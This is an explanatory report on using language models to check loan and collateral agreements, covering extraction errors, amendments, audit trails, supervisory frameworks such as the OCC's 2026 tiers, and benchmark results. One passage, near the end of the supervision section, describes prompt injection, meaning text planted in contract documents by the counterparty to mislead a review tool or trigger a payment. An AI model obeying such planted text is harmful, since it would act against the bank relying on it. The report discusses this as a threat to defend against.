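# Using language models to check financial contracts: reliability, altered documents and audit trails

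## What a contract check involves and what can go wrong

Banks, investment funds and law firms use language models, AI systems that read and write text, to check financial contracts. Most are loan agreements. Others are collateral agreements, in which one party to a trade pledges assets to cover what it may owe the other. A check usually starts with a question, such as how much a borrower may still draw or whether a company has kept its debt under the agreed limit. The answer depends on a few numbers and dates in a long document and its amendments, and a mistake can lead a lender to pay out money it never agreed to lend.

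### Early automation

Banks automated some of this reading before the current models existed. JPMorgan Chase began using a program called COiN (Contract Intelligence) on commercial loan agreements in June 2016, according to The Star's *JPMorgan marshals an army of developers to automate high finance* (2017). Matt Zames, then the bank's chief operating officer, wrote in *Redefining the Financial Services Industry* that COiN could extract 150 data points from 12,000 credit agreements a year in seconds, compared with as many as 360,000 hours by hand. That is up to 30 hours an agreement. Zames also attributed about 80% of loan servicing errors to misinterpreted contracts, but he gave no error rate for COiN.

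By 2025, researchers were testing general-purpose language models on similar work. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with questions about 102 commercial contracts from CUAD, a public dataset in which law students working under experienced lawyers had marked 41 types of clause. *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (Legal 500, 2026) describes corporate lenders using tools that summarize borrowers' documents, flag covenant problems and help draft the credit committee memo, often without anyone having formally decided to use them for credit decisions.

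### How a loan agreement sets a credit limit

The central figure is the commitment, the amount a lender promises to lend. The National Law Review's *Negotiating Credit Agreements* (2025) explains that in a revolving facility the borrower can draw money up to that amount, repay it and draw it again, much as with a credit card. Larger loans often have several lenders, each with its own commitment, and an administrative agent that handles notices and payments for all of them. "Credit limit" is a broader term for the most that a lender must or may lend, or have at risk, under a contract.

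A commitment can contain sublimits, which are smaller caps for particular uses. A common one covers letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a third party on the borrower's behalf. The sublimit is normally part of the total commitment, so a program that adds a $40 million letter-of-credit sublimit to a $75 million commitment overstates the limit by $40 million.

These figures can be many pages apart. Cal-Maine Foods' *Second Amended and Restated Credit Agreement* (2026) opens with about 25 pages of definitions. The conditions for each drawing are on page 60, the financial covenants on page 74 and the rules for amendments on page 93. The lenders' commitments are in a schedule, a kind of appendix, at the back. The definitions matter as much as the amounts. Loan agreements generally define more than 200 terms, according to O'Reilly's *Covenants and the Loan Agreement*, and some definitions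 are formulas.

A check can also go wrong by using the wrong version of the contract. Cal-Maine's agreement replaces one from 2021, which replaced one from 2018, and a bank may well keep all three in the same folder. Between such replacements, a short amendment can change a few numbers and leave the rest of the text as it was. A 2026 amendment that Compass Diversified disclosed cut the amount available for additional loans from $250 million to $150 million. It also set a maximum debt ratio of 5.75 for the quarter ending 30 September 2026 and 5.25 from the December quarter, so the limit depends on the date. A file may also contain amendments that never took effect, for instance because too few lenders approved them. Routine changes usually need the approval of a majority of lenders, and changes to core economic terms need all of them.

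A covenant is a promise the borrower makes in the loan agreement, such as to deliver accounts on time or to refrain from taking on new debt. Financial covenants set a ratio that the borrower must stay within. A common one caps total debt at a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of the cash a business generates. The parties negotiate what counts toward EBITDA. Under a cap of 3.0, every $1 million that a generous definition adds to EBITDA allows another $3 million of debt. The law firm Daeryun Law reports substantial litigation over such definitions. Some covenants apply throughout the loan, while others apply only when the borrower takes a particular step, such as borrowing more.

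The borrower reports the figures in a periodic compliance certificate. A breach can give the lenders the right to demand early repayment even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

### An example agreement

The following loan is invented, and small enough to check by hand.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revolving commitment in the original agreement | $50 million |
| Revolving commitment from 1 July 2026, by amendment | $60 million |
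| Commitments of the three lenders, in a schedule | $25 million, $20 million and $15 million |
| Financial covenant | Total debt of no more than 3.0 times EBITDA, including after each new drawing |
| Amount already drawn | $48 million |
| Total debt, including the amount drawn | $57 million |
| EBITDA | $20 million |
| New drawing that the borrower requests on 15 July 2026 | $8 million |

Even here, wrong answers are easy to reach. The correct commitment is $60 million, which leaves room for the drawing, but the drawing would break the debt covenant. Someone who stops at the first line of the schedule finds a limit of $25 million, less than the borrower has already drawn. Someone who reads only the original agreement misses the amendment, finds a limit of $50 million and refuses the request because drawings would reach $56 million. That refusal is defensible, but the reason for it is false,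 and a test that scored only the final yes or no would not detect the error.

### Three jobs for a model

Lenders give models three rather different jobs on a contract like this, and success at one says little about the others.

Extraction means copying contract terms, such as an amount of 60,000,000, a currency or a starting date of 1 July 2026, into structured fields. A good system attaches a source quotation, which gives the exact passage supporting the answer and its location.

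Testing means applying the term to the borrower's figures. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, break a covenant test into interpreting the clause, identifying the limit that applies and calculating the result. They sensibly allow "undetermined" as an answer when figures are missing, since a forced yes or no would hide the gap. In their tests, models that read a clause and answered directly did far worse on borrowers just past the limit, the cases a lender most needs to get right, than on borrowers with plenty of room.

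The remaining job is to find terms that are wrong or missing. The checker has to notice that two figures disagree or that an expected clause is absent, so there may be no passage to copy.

An American shipping case shows how much can depend on that last job. Prudential Insurance had lent money to the shipping company U.S. Lines against a first mortgage on eight ships. By 1986 the company had paid the debt down to $92,885,000, and the two sides amended the mortgage to record the new balance. The drafter mistakenly changed section 33 of the mortgage instead of section 31, and left three zeros off the balance, writing it as $92,885. Section 31 still gave the old balance of about $126.9 million, so the mortgage now contained two wrong figures. The correct one was in an exhibit attached to the same amendment.

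U.S. Lines filed for bankruptcy that November. U.S. Lines, its other creditors and General Electric Capital, which had an interest in a second mortgage on the ships, argued that Prudential's priority covered only $92,885. In March 1988 Prudential settled with U.S. Lines by giving up 17.5% of what it would receive from selling the ships. It then beat General Electric Capital in the district court and again in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *The Prudential Insurance Company of America v. S.S. American Lancer* (1989). All the parties conceded that the figure was a clerical error, and General Electric Capital had known the true balance all along. The judges did not decide what would happen if the error had misled someone.

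Prudential won, but the typo still cost it a share of its sale proceeds and led to a dispute that ran into 1989. A model asked to extract the balance from that amendment could have returned $92,885 with an exact source quotation, and the extraction would have been correct. Finding the typo requires comparing the amendment with the exhibit or with section 31.

### From file to answer

A review system consists of the file conversion, language model, rules, calculations and records that together turn a contract file into answers. An error at any stage tends to cause errors in later stages.

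The first step is to collect the documents. If the amendment is missing from the folder, the answer will be the unamended figure of $50 million, even if every later step is done correctly.

Software then converts the files into plain text. Tables can lose their columns, which can separate a lender's name from its amount. Headings can break too. One plain-text conversion of the Cal-Maine Foods agreement splits the word "Schedule" into "S" and "CHEDULE" on separate lines, so a simple search for "Schedule 2.1" would miss the list of commitments. Programs can also misread number formats. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), which describes tests at Germany's central bank, includes a sample output that quotes a principal amount of "up to EUR 10.000". A program with English settings would read this German notation for ten thousand euros as ten euros.

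Next, the relevant passages have to reach the model. The central bank's testers chose models that could take in an entire prospectus at once. Systems that search a document and pass on only excerpts may give the model the covenant without the definition of EBITDA that governs it.

The model then fills in the fields. A typical error is that it puts a number from the contract in the wrong field, such as one lender's $25 million in the field for the total. The central bank's testers forced each model's output into a fixed structure, which ensures that the amount field contains an amount but not that the amount is correct. A further step turned the fields into a verdict on eligibility, with a reason and a source.

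The next step is to apply the rules and do the arithmetic. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, gives the principle "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". Ordinary code multiplies reliably, but it applies whatever rule a programmer wrote. If the rule tests the borrower's existing debt and leaves out the new drawing, the arithmetic will be correct but the result of the check will be wrong.

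Finally, the system writes an answer and a human reviewer checks it. The answer may not match the system's calculation, and a busy reviewer may approve it without opening the contract.

Small error rates accumulate along such a chain. If six stages each go right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the final answer is right about 89% of the time.

### Precision, recall and false positives

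Say a bank has 100 contracts, of which 10 have a real problem. A system flags 12 of them, and 8 of those flags are correct. Three measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the system wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or about 4.4%.

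Precision depends heavily on how common the problems are. If the same system checks 1,000 contracts with only 10 problems among them, and its recall and false positive rate hold steady, it will produce 8 correct flags and 44 false ones, and precision will fall to 15%. A buyer who sees only the first result will badly underestimate how many false alarms staff will have to clear.

Results also depend on what the testers count as a hit. Liu and colleagues gave credit only when a model's quotation covered the whole passage that human labellers had marked, so half a clause counted as a miss. About 70% of their test questions had no relevant clause in the contract, so a model that always answered "no related clause" would have been right on about 70% of them, with a recall of zero. They tracked false "no related clause" answers separately, which is good practice for anyone whose main worry is a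 missing term.

### Reliability and auditability

A reliable review system gives correct answers, keeps giving them after changes that don't affect the contract's terms, and gives a different answer when the terms do change. It should still answer $60 million if the example amendment is saved in another file format. If the amendment's starting date is moved to 1 August, the system should give the limit for 15 July as $50 million again.

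Existing measures mostly cover stability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four dimensions from safety engineering: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to disturbances such as rewording or a new date format, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited damage when failures happen. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines consistency as whether the same task gives the same outcome when run several times.

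Rabanser and colleagues keep all four separate from raw accuracy. Their formula for consistent outcomes gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A tool that answered $50 million on every run would therefore be perfectly consistent, whether or not that was correct. Their robustness tests would not show whether a tool responds to a real amendment, because they change wording and format but not meaning. Contract checks therefore need separate tests for correctness and for response to real changes.

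*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards. It distinguishes this from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people. The distinction is helpful here because a person can compare a quotation with a contract without understanding the inside of a neural network. In *Statement 4*, the Australian government asks agencies to be able to trace and inspect decisions and processes across an AI system's whole life. A single contract check is auditable if another person can reconstruct how the system reached its answer and repeat the check.

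A system can have either property without the other. One tool might return the correct $60 million for the example loan in every trial but keep no source quotation and no copy of the files it read. Ahuja would count that as a traceability failure even though the answer is right. Legal 500 explains why this matters in practice. If AI contributed materially to a credit decision, someone at the bank will eventually have to explain what the tool reviewed, ignored and assumed. A second tool might save every file, prompt and quotation but return $50 million because nobody gave it the amendment. An auditor could find the cause in minutes, but the lender would still have acted on a wrong answer in July.

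## Deciding how much control a use needs: supervision and law

The harm a wrong answer does depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose a review system reads the example loan but misses the few words that apply the debt covenant to each new drawing. The system then reports that the borrower may draw the $8 million it wants.

A lawyer might use this system as a search aid, asking what restricts a new drawing and then reading the listed passages in the agreement itself. The missing words are probably on a page the lawyer has opened.

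A bank might instead have the system fill in its limit database, with an employee confirming each entry. If the employee misses the words too, the database shows $12 million available with no condition, and everyone who consults it relies on the same wrong entry.

Or the bank might let the system release drawings by itself. On 15 July the system pays out $8 million, which raises the borrower's debt to $65 million, or 3.25 times EBITDA. The lenders then have a larger claim on a company that owes more than the agreement allows.

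Michael Hsu made a similar distinction in 2024, as acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. In a speech covered in the ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he compared AI with electronic trading, which first supplied information to human traders, then assisted them and finally executed trades. He wanted banks to set clear controls between each phase and the next. With contract tools, the move to a new phase is easy to miss because someone only has to connect the model's output to another program, without changing the model.

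### What US supervisors replaced in April 2026

For 15 years, US banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on risk models that underestimated how far losses would move together, and too few independent people had challenged the results. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and ongoing monitoring.

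The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC published it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

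For contract checks, the definition of a model matters more than the size threshold. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

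Ahuja recommends using a language model to read the covenant and ordinary code to calculate the ratio. The April guidance covers neither part of such a system, because the language model is too new and the code is too simple.

The agencies still expect banks to manage the risks of generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that other risk-management and governance practices should support the use of these tools, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

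### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general, under Executive Order 14434, so the term covers document-search tools as well as autonomous agents. The OCC (2026) discloses in the framework that it used AI to help prepare the text and that a person reviewed and approved it.

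The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a loan paid out on a misread covenant is a credit or operational problem whether a person or a model misread it.

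The framework's main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure or misuse, and that technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. In the example loan, ten lines of code that release any drawing within the $60 million commitment would need more control than the best available model used for a lawyer's searches.

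The OCC groups 16 control topics under six pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what follows if its output or action is unfit for that purpose.
- Control: the safeguards against wrong or unauthorized actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: how the bank contains and repairs a failure while its essential work continues.
- Assurance: the evidence that the controls still work.

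A bank needs to settle a system's purpose before deciding how much control it needs. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, highlights the OCC's suggestion that banks state a system's boundaries in terms they can test. "Shows passages to the legal department and cannot write to the limit database" meets that standard because a tester can try to make the system write there, whereas "helps lawyers find clauses" sets no boundary to test.

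The OCC also suggests that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before the bank uses it in decisions. Using the tool outside its approved purpose can count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if an analyst copies the search aid's correct answer of $60 million into the limit database, the bank is using the tool for a purpose nobody approved.

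### Placing the three uses in the tiers

Examiners may also sort uses into four tiers, based on seven factors that Steptoe lists: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance means where the system comes from, including any outside supplier. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability as whether someone can trace an output to a reason that would satisfy a legal duty, such as a lender's duty to tell applicants why it refused them credit.

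The first three columns below summarize the tiers described in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). None of its examples is a tool for loan limits, so the last column is an inference.

| Tier | Profile | OCC's examples | Contract use (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Direct action that is hard to reverse; high impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions | Releasing drawings |
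| 2, high | Direct action, or heavy weight in a decision; a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; handling of money-laundering alerts | Filling the limit database |
| 3, moderate | Support for decisions, with mandatory human approval; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; assisted research | Search aid for lawyers |
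| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | General questions from employees; internal productivity tools | Practice searches on invented contracts |

A tool that releases drawings is in effect a payment agent, so it belongs in the same tier. The search aid belongs in Tier 3, one tier above the general question tools it resembles, because a private loan agreement contains a customer's financial data.

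The limit database is harder to classify. An employee approves each entry before anyone uses it, as in Tier 3, and the bank can correct an entry in seconds. But the bank cannot so easily recover a drawing it paid out because of a wrong entry, and later decisions rely heavily on the figure. Tier 2 therefore seems the sensible starting point, and the bank could move to Tier 3 if it can show that the employees who approve entries catch errors.

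That placement assumes somebody checks each drawing separately. If another program automatically pays out any request within the recorded limit, the employee's confirmation is the last human step before money leaves the bank. In that case, the database tool and the payment program together belong in Tier 1, even if each looks modest by itself. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists interdependencies as one of the factors a bank may consider. A bank that classifies its tools one at a time could miss the interdependency between these two.

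### Human approval, changing models and planted text

Much of the difference between tiers is in what the human does. The OCC separates "human-in-the-loop" control, in which a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from "human-on-the-loop" control, in which a person monitors the system and can step in. It also warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or stop an action.

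For the example loan, the employee confirming $60 million should at least see the amendment and the schedule of lenders, and be able to send the entry back. Someone who sees only a number and an "approve" button, several hundred times a day, can check very little. Whether reviewers with the right documents and authority catch most errors is a separate, empirical question.

The system may also change after the bank approves it. Steptoe describes the OCC's concern that testing once may not be enough when outputs vary between runs or a supplier updates the model. Some of these changes are hard for the bank to detect. Many software vendors build on another company's model, so a bank can depend on a firm with which it has no contract, yet it remains accountable for the result. A bank buying a contract-reading tool would benefit from negotiating advance notice of model changes and the right to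 test the new version before it goes live. Without notice, the bank may be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the cybersecurity threats in the framework include prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a document to steer the model reading it. Contract checks are exposed to it because the other side often drafts or edits the documents. Planted text could mislead a lawyer using a search aid, or trigger a payment if the system releases drawings.

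The OCC treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. Limiting those permissions is a simple protection, since a sentence planted in a document cannot make a search tool pay out money if the tool has no access to the payment system. Where a bank grants that access, the framework points to limits on how much an agent can do in a given time and to switches that stop it.

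Switching off a lending agent could breach the loan agreement if the lender then refuses a valid drawing. Anyone who installs an off switch therefore needs staff who can process drawings by hand the same day.

### Principles without fixed rules

The three uses are a fairly good argument for principles over fixed rules. A fixed rule for "language models" would put the same burden on the search aid as on the payment agent, and it would not cover the ten lines of code. It would also soon be out of date, and the OCC already expects to revise its framework regularly. Even the critical commentary in American Banker accepts that rigid use of SR 11-7, which regulators wrote for statistical models, created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption of language models.

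That commentary objected to the lack of a replacement in the April guidance. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results, and banks would have to work out acceptable answers alone. Banks also have reason to doubt that guidance is ever entirely voluntary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

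The November framework partly addresses this complaint by showing banks which uses concern the OCC and why. Banks still don't know what would be good enough, because the OCC attaches no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls to the tiers. If 2% of the entries in a limit database are wrong, for example, a bank has no official figure to compare that with, so it has to choose a tolerable error rate and defend it. A large bank with its own validation staff can probably do this, but a small one may adopt whatever rate its vendor suggests, and the vendor has an interest in a lenient one.

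A bank that misjudges how much control a use needs now faces less risk from its examiners. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", which is a formal finding that a bank must correct. Under a standard that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can do so only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the AI framework is not sufficient grounds in itself. A bank that wrongly refuses a valid drawing may still face a claim from its borrower for breach of contract, even if its examiner has no objection.

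The framework also leaves out many of the people who check financial contracts. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It does not cover investment funds, law firms or state-chartered banks, which have their own regulators. The state regulators' national association published a separate AI framework in September 2026. Mayer Brown expects the federal framework to affect companies that sell AI services to banks, through the terms that banks demand.

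### The European Union, Britain and Singapore

The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses. In credit, the list covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or sets their credit scores. It excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Checking a corporate loan agreement is not on the list, even when the system releases $8 million by itself, a use that would probably rank highest under the OCC's approach. The results differ because the Act's credit entry protects individuals who need a loan, while the OCC is also concerned with the bank's own losses.

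A corporate loan can still involve a high-risk use. If the company's founder personally guarantees the debt and the system scores the founder's ability to pay, that scoring would probably count as high-risk. A tool that only copied the terms of the guarantee would not be evaluating anyone's ability to pay.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For a corporate contract tool, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is likely to matter sooner. It has applied since January 2025 and requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to manage the risks of relying on those suppliers.

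Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. A British bank therefore has grounds to cover both the language model and the code that applies the covenant in one policy, whereas the American guidance of April 2026 leaves both out.

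In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, so its figures are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current practice.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and agents along with older kinds of AI. Financial institutions would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Reliance would separate the three contract uses much as autonomy does in the OCC's tiers. Complexity could have the opposite effect, since a search aid built on a large language model is far more complex than a short payment program.

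### Records the law requires

Few of these rules cover the records of a corporate contract check in much detail. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the organizations using them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Neither duty applies to a tool that reads corporate loan agreements, because such tools are not on the Act's high-risk list.

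American law requires banks to record the loan more than the reasoning behind it. Regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law, require a bank to record each extension of credit above $10,000 unless real estate secures it. The record must include the borrower's name and address and the amount, purpose and date, and the bank must keep it for five years. Regulation B, a fair-lending rule, requires lenders to keep credit applications for a time, but it doesn't count drawing on a credit line within an established limit as an application. A bank could comply with both without recording which amendment its system read.

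The OCC's framework is not binding, but it goes further by pointing banks toward evidence from which they could reconstruct important outputs and actions. A possible lawsuit is a stronger reason to keep this evidence. New York law governs many American loan agreements and generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. A bank that kept logs only for the EU's six-month minimum could delete those of the 15 July drawing in mid-January, probably before the borrower's audited accounts for the year had arrived. Keeping them for the life of the loan and six years afterwards would be safer.

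## Extracting credit limits and other terms

Extraction can fail when a document is missing, even though it looks like the easiest of a lender's three jobs because the contract already contains the answer. A system that lacks the July amendment to the example loan can report the outdated $50 million figure and support it with an exact quotation from the original agreement. A better model would make the same mistake, so much of the protection has to come from the steps before and after the model reads the documents.

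### Converting the file

A lender can convert a contract to plain text or to a format that keeps headings and tables, or send the PDF straight to the model. Plain text works with any model but loses the most structure. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, the German central bank study, researchers at Anhalt University of Applied Sciences started with text full of odd characters and uneven spacing. One of their models repeated itself and produced broken output, mostly on long prospectuses. Cleaning the text solved the problem, and they switched to a converter that marks headings and tables.

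Keeping the layout also helps the people who check the answers. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the law firm GÖRG are developing for company takeovers. Its converter records the page and position of each paragraph and table, so a lawyer can see the passage behind an answer highlighted on the original page.

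Sending the PDF itself gives the model the visual layout of each table. However, loan agreements are long and may exceed model providers' file size limits.

Whatever the format, adding up the amounts in the schedule of lenders is a simple way to check the conversion. If the example loan's schedule adds up to $45 million but the stated total is $60 million, the conversion probably dropped the line for the $15 million lender.

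### Assembling the agreement and its amendments

The terms in force are those of the original agreement as amended, and often no single file contains them all. A lender can merge the documents into a "conformed copy" for the model to read, or give the model all the documents and let it work out which wording applies.

A conformed copy is easier to read and search, but a model may not produce an accurate one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models merged amendments into statutes. The merged text was exactly right in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. Some of the differences from the correct text may have been trivial, but a lender should still treat a model's copy as a reading aid and quote from the signed documents.

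If the model receives every document, it needs a rule for conflicts between them. In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) tell their model to treat a later amendment as overriding the original where they conflict, and to fetch both when they cover the same subject. They work for Syntheia, which sells document search for legal work. Their rule is sensible but too simple for a credit limit, because an amendment can be signed before it takes effect. On 30 June 2026 the example loan's limit was still $50 million, even if everyone had signed the amendment in May. The file therefore needs a register that lists each document's signing date and effective date, the document it changes, and proof that enough lenders approved it.

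Missing documents can distort test results too. In one of Syntheia's test runs, 11 of 15 questions had no answer in the files, because the sample included amendments without the agreements they amended. Both methods being compared correctly reported that the information was absent, so they appeared to perform equally well. Matching amendments to their agreements is still planned work for Hübers and colleagues, so for now a person should probably put the related documents together.

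### The whole document or selected passages

Once the file is complete, the system can give the model all of it, or search for relevant passages and send only those. Sending the whole file avoids the risk that a search misses something. Searching makes each question cheaper and also works when the file is too large for the model to read at once.

Hany and colleagues compared giving a model the whole file with giving it only the ten passages that a search ranked highest. They tested both methods on six deal documents, including two amendments to credit facilities. A second model compared each pair of answers with a reference answer. It rated the methods equal on 16 of 18 questions and the whole file better on the other two, which both depended on several clauses that refer to one another. The search had probably missed one of those clauses, though the researchers could not confirm it.

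In another version, a model chose sections from an index and ordinary code fetched every clause those sections referred to. Its answers tied with those produced from the whole file on all 18 questions. A tie can also mean that both answers were equally wrong, and with so few questions, the true rate of ties could be as low as 81%.

The study also includes a rule for when sending the whole file is cheaper than searching it. Suppliers charge less to reread text they have recently stored. At the study's prices, a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost $3.00 when new and $0.30 when stored. If the whole file has *C* tokens and the search sends *R* tokens per question, the whole file is cheaper per question when 0.30*C* < 3.00*R*, or *C* < 10*R*. The search sent about 9,400 tokens per question, so the two methods cost the same for a file of about 94,000 tokens. The rule assumes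 that questions come in quick succession, because the stored copy expires after five minutes.

In that test, giving the model the whole file cost about 8 cents a question, and using search cost about 3 cents. The difference hardly matters beside an $8 million drawing, so for a credit limit it seems better to give the model the whole agreement with all its amendments whenever they fit in its context window.

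The models in the central bank study were more accurate on shorter prospectuses, even though the long ones fitted comfortably in the context window. LEXI splits long documents into overlapping groups of pages, asks a model the same questions about each group, and uses a further model call to reconcile the answers. On the example loan, that last call might have to choose between one lender's $25 million and the total of $60 million, so it would need to be tested separately.

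### Defining the output fields

"Credit limit" is too vague as a field name. In the example loan, it could mean the total commitment, one lender's share or the $12 million the borrower has not yet drawn. A usable definition gives the term, the parties and the date, such as "total revolving commitment of all lenders on 15 July 2026".

The central bank system records each amount as worded in the prospectus and in a standard form, along with a quotation that includes some of the surrounding text. A reviewer can then tell whether the model found the wrong amount or converted the right one incorrectly. LEXI labels each answer "exact" if the model copied it, "not found" if the document lacks the information, and "inferred" if the model had to deduce or reformat something, in which case a credit limit deserves a closer look.

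When models are allowed to answer "not found", they sometimes do so even though the contract contains the term. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" in about 7% of cases, and a compressed version of the small open model Qwen3 8B did so in about 31%. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, never made this mistake, yet it had one of the lowest overall scores. Its F1, the usual overall measure, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.188, compared with 0.644 for the best model, GPT-4.1 mini. A tester therefore needs to count both the terms a model misses and the ones it makes up.

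### What guidance adds: the ISDA test

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) publishes standard contracts for derivatives trading. One of them, the credit support annex, sets out when each party must post collateral to the other. Its "threshold" clause works as a credit limit by setting how much a party may owe before it must post anything. If the threshold is $10 million and a party owes $12 million, it must post $2 million. A separate clause sets a minimum transfer amount, perhaps $500,000, to avoid trivial payments. A system that swapped the threshold and the minimum transfer amount would calculate the collateral as $11.5 million instead of $2 million.

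ISDA's *Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* (2025) tested eight models on extracting five terms from 60 annexes: the threshold, the minimum transfer amount, the rounding rule, the base currency and the eligible currencies. The models had to return the terms in the Common Domain Model, a standard data format for financial contracts. Each model did this twice, once with general instructions and the format, and once with added explanations and examples of how these clauses usually appear.

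ISDA published its scores as charts. *Resource-Efficient LLM Application for Structured Transformation of Unstructured Financial Contracts* (Mridul and Seneviratne, 2025) gives the numbers and adds results for CDMizer, Mridul and Seneviratne's own system. They ran it with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model that a bank can run on its own computers. The table shows percentage scores on the two hardest clauses.

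| Model | Threshold, no guidance | Threshold, with guidance | Minimum transfer, no guidance | Minimum transfer, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 92 | 37 | 93 |
| o1 | 80 | 90 | 37 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 88 | 30 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 90 | 38 | 90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88 | 90 | 35 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 85 | 37 | 83 |
| Nova Pro | 88 | 90 | 37 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 82 | 37 | 70 |
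| CDMizer with Qwen3-30B | 46 | 88 | 58 | 79 |

The currency and rounding clauses were much easier. The eight models ISDA tested scored 85% to 98% on them without guidance and 88% to 100% with it.

The poor results on minimum transfer amounts probably have more than one cause. ISDA attributes them to confusion with thresholds and other figures, but five quite different models all scored exactly 37%, which suggests a shared cause such as the output format. CDMizer's result also suggests that format matters. Its code prepares an empty form with the correct structure and the model only fills in the blanks. Without examples, it beat all eight larger models on this clause. Some of the benefit of guidance may therefore come from showing a model how to write its answer down. A lender could get that benefit simply by adding a page of definitions and examples to the prompt.

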